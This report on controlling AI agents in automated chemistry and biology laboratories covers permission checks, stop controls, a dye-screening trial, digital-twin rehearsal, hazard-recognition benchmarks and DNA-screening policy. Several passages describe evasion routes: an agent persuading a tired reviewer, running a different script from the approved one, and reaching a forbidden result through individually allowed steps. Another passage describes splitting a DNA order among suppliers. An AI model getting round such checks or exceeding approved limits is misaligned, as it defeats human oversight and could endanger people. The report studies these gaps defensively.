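1. People list the actions that the agent may take, and the software refuses everything else. A list of forbidden actions alone is weaker, because its authors have to think of every danger.
2. For each campaign, people approve limits such as the goal, the samples, the methods and the number of experiments.
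3. Before each action, the software checks the request against those limits and against the current state of the equipment.
4. Requests outside the routine go to a person, and riskier ones go to someone with more authority.
5. A stop control lets people halt the work whether or not the agent cooperates.

For the catalyst, the tiers of approval might look like this:

| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
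| Repeat the impurity test within the approved budget | Software |
| Run the test at a temperature that nobody has tried | The chemist |
| Use a gas that is new to the laboratory | The chemist and a safety officer |
| Heat more than 1 gram of used catalyst in air | Nobody, unless the laboratory first changes the rule |

Under the last row, changing a rule and approving an experiment are separate decisions. Otherwise, an agent could persuade a tired reviewer to grant an exception for one run.

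Step 3 may require inspecting the lab bench. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) describes a laboratory robot whose software compares camera images with written conditions before and after each task. If a condition is not met before a task, the system can reorder the tasks, check again or ask a person to step in.

A stop control has to act on the instruments or on the software that passes requests to them, so a message asking the agent to stop does not count as one. People also have to decide beforehand what stopping should involve, since cutting the power to a hot reactor may also cut its cooling.

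### An agent with permission to measure

Aspuru-Guzik reports a trial of such a system on an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs the molecules in it. The agent proposed a set of 28 small reactions, which chemists reviewed and prepared by hand. Of these, 24 tested six oxidants or oxidant mixtures at four strengths each for making a dye, and four were controls. The agent then chose which reaction to measure next, interpreted the results and ranked the oxidants. Each measurement used one injection of a sample into the instrument.

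Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits on the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the reactions it could measure. A researcher approved them once and separately switched on the agent's permission to run experiments. Every request then had to pass these checks:

1. Software on the laboratory's server checked the emergency stop, the permission switch and the campaign limits.
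2. The database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to one of the researcher's projects.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer confirmed that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument and that the queue had room.
4. A status check caught runs that failed to start.

The agent could not approve its own campaign, delete records or edit the history of its actions. The checks refused or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls (requests to other software).

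| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The reaction was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| The researcher had not switched on permission to run | 1 | Laboratory server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
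| The queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

When the agent tried to run an injection without permission, the software blocked it, and the agent posted the request in a shared project room for the researcher to review. The other refusals were for duplicates and clashes. The trial therefore shows the checks work in ordinary use, but hardly tests them against an agent trying to get round them.

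Within its limits, the agent worked alone for long periods. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 reactions and analysed 16 results. The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 reactions, and the agent flagged the other two as probable failed transfers. It found that potassium permanganate at the highest strength made the most dye. The best reactions with the next three oxidants made about 7% to 8% as much. A separate analysis of the same data in the instrument maker's software gave the same top result and similar figures.

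The trial also showed that the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every reaction to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. Because the interface couldn't handle the change, it went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. A laboratory needs an official way to change limits, because people under time pressure will otherwise bypass the approval step.

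The limit covered 20 of the 32 injections. The other 12 did not count because they fell outside the campaign. Eleven were single runs that the agent submitted before the researcher approved the campaign, and one was a blank run used to develop the method. A limit on an instrument should count all of the agent's uses of it, by any route.

The software that checks the injection budget and the emergency stop runs in the same process as the agent. As Aspuru-Guzik describes it, the service on the instrument's computer does not repeat those two checks. Repeating them there would enforce the limits even if the agent or a fault bypassed the first checks. The emergency stop is designed to refuse new runs but let a current injection finish. Nobody used it during the trial.

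The injection limit also affected how the agent searched. The researchers ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent, using Claude Opus 5, received saved data only for the reactions it chose. It identified the best reaction in two of three campaigns with a limit of four injections, and in all 14 with a limit of eight or more. It typically reached that reaction at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one campaign with 28 injections, which was enough to measure every reaction, the agent went through the plate in order and reached the best reaction at the 21st injection. Because this happened in a single campaign, it is only weak evidence that a budget changes how an agent searches. The simulations also did not compare the agent with a Bayesian optimiser, which might have done as well.

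### Rehearsing each command

Google's VERID checks whether a command is physically possible in the laboratory as it currently stands. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe a "digital twin", a running model of the equipment that tracks every plate, lid, pipette tip and volume of liquid. The system works as follows:

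1. The agent can ask the model about the current state, such as how much liquid a well contains.
2. The agent writes a block of commands. The software copies the model, runs the commands on the copy and rejects any that would pipette into a covered plate, overfill a well or make parts collide.
3. In supervised runs, an operator approves the script, and the approval applies only to the exact version that passed the rehearsal.
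4. Just before the robot starts, the software checks the commands again, in case the state of the laboratory has changed.
5. During the run, it records the modelled state, the commands and video on one timeline.

Step 3 closes a loophole, since an agent could otherwise win approval for one script and run another.

In one test, the software rejected the agent's plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough 71.2 millimetres long, because the tips span at least 72 millimetres. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead and left the eighth dry. This passed the rehearsal but spoiled the measurements, because dye clinging to the inside of the seven wet tips added about 41% to what they later delivered and made the dry tip look faulty. The agent found the cause by repeating the procedure with a different tip left dry.

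The rehearsal also did not reveal a fault in another test, in which the robot pipetted at the very bottom of each well. Each step should have halved the dye concentration, but three of the four dyes were diluted by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. An operator found the cause by watching the video. Software can therefore confirm that a procedure is possible even when its results will not be meaningful.

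VERID has rules against hazardous combinations of reagents, but all the tests used food colouring and water, so they could not show whether the rules work. Automated biosecurity screening is still only planned.

### Whether a language model can recognise a hazard

Aspuru-Guzik's checks do not test whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. The paper suggests adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before people approve the limits. This agent would have to detect dangers that no written rule covers.

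*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability in 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, answering nearly 87% correctly. In the scenarios, models had to list the hazards themselves, and none scored above 70%. On average they scored 70% for the most common hazards but only 53% for mistakes people might make while doing the work.

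In one scenario, students heated ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Models commonly focused on the most dramatic danger and neglected others. If a model had an independent 70% chance of spotting each of three hazards in an experiment, it would find all three only about a third of the time.

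GPT-4o-mini scored highest at listing hazards, partly because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to give the same number of hazards, GPT-4o did better. Giving models reference material often lowered their scores, while training a small model on the benchmark's own questions raised its scores.

All 19 models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The gap between recognising a correct answer and producing a complete list is worth testing in any new model, because a safety reviewer has to produce the list. *LABSHIELD* (2026) comes closer to laboratory work by testing whether models can recognise hazards and plan safe actions from an operator's point of view. Until a model has passed such tests on the laboratory's own procedures, people can let it add warnings but should not let it remove any.

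### Hazardous knowledge

An experiment can be safe to run and still produce a result that would help someone cause great harm. People call such work dual-use research because the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. Research that might have such a result needs a favourable independent review, which should take no more than 90 days where practicable. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy looks at the possible consequences. Judging those consequences usually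 requires a person, although software can easily check a list.

The policy also requires researchers to keep reassessing their work. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. An agent that proposes 160 reactions a day could continue well past that point before anyone reads its results. A laboratory therefore needs software that pauses the agent when early warning signs appear and calls a qualified person.

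The policy mostly exempts purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, but applies once a proposal includes plans to make them. Connecting a design program to a robotic laboratory can therefore change the legal status of the work as well as its physical risk.

As of December 2026, the policy is only partly in operation. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research remains in force until that guidance and the new review bodies exist. The government strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight.

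### Checking orders and customers

Many biological experiments need synthetic DNA, which gives people a chance to check a project before lab work begins. The supplier screens each order by comparing the sequence with those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and verifying who the customer is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), US screening guidance began in 2010 as a voluntary best practice.

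A stricter policy followed on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. An agent would find this permission check harder to avoid because it is built into the instrument.

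The requirements phase in and take full effect in October 2027. They do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market, but neither has become law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for such a law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

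Remote laboratories run experiments for customers who may never visit. When such a laboratory buys DNA, the supplier can verify the laboratory but may learn nothing about the person or agent that sent the instructions. NTI's account describes customer checks for sales of DNA and synthesisers, but mentions no equivalent duty for laboratories that run other people's experiments. As a condition of service, a remote laboratory can still verify each customer, ask who is responsible for any agent that places orders and require a stated purpose.

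### Harmless steps that add up

Permission systems usually check one request at a time, so an agent can reach a forbidden result through steps that are each allowed. Suppose a laboratory limits each run to 1 gram of an unstable compound. A campaign of 60 runs could still leave 60 grams in one waste bottle. This can happen without any bad intent if the agent keeps choosing informative experiments that the rule allows.

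Each test in a series might answer an ordinary question about a microbe, while the results together answer one that the laboratory would have refused to study. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that people can validate each software tool once, as they do a laboratory analyser, but that the agent's choice of which tools to combine, and with what inputs, remains unvalidated.

DNA screening has the same weakness. In comments reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers, so that no supplier sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and that DNA can be altered without making it from scratch.

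Laboratories can counter this partly by tracking totals across all runs and users. For the unstable compound, the software would add up the amount in storage and refuse any run that would push it over the limit. Delley and colleagues plan to have VERID track what each container holds and where the contents came from, so that it could recognise a set of steps as DNA synthesis and send it for screening.

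Totals do not work for knowledge, because nobody can add up how close a set of results comes to a dangerous capability. A person has to review the project as a whole. Each week, someone who has not approved the individual steps could compare the completed experiments in the audit log with the project's originally approved purpose. This reviewer should have the authority to pause the project. Even so, a review within one laboratory cannot detect a project that someone has divided among several.

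### Safeguards before autonomy

Researchers disagree over how strong the safeguards must be before an agent gets more freedom. *Risks of AI Scientists* (Xiangru Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues for putting safeguards ahead of autonomy. It proposes regulating the people who use agents, aligning the agents and making sure they understand feedback from their surroundings. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (Leong, Griesbach and colleagues, 2025) also calls for attention to safety, and Aspuru-Guzik, a co-author, cites it in support of keeping agents within safety controls.

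One argument against requiring frequent approval is that it wastes time. If a person had needed to approve each of the 13 reactions that the dye-screening agent submitted during its longest unattended stretch, the instrument would have been idle for much of that time. A 90-day review lasts as long as 240 of SAMPLE's nine-hour rounds. Delay can also cause harm, for example by holding up a treatment or a toxicity test. Requiring more approvals doesn't always improve safety either, because reviewers with too many requests may approve them without reading them.

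DNA screening involves the same trade-off. Esvelt supports the new US policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Their goals also include keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain.

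The automatic checks caused little delay in the dye trial because they stopped fewer than 3% of the agent's tool calls. Waiting for people takes longer. When people can state the limits in advance, approving them once and letting software enforce them seems to preserve most of the speed. Tang and colleagues' order of priorities is more persuasive when people do not yet know what the limits should be, or when one mistake could do irreversible harm.

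A laboratory can also extend permissions gradually. The dye-screening agent could only measure reactions that chemists had already prepared. The researchers next want it to choose which reactions to prepare. It could then choose hazardous ones, and its permission system does not yet check for chemical hazards.
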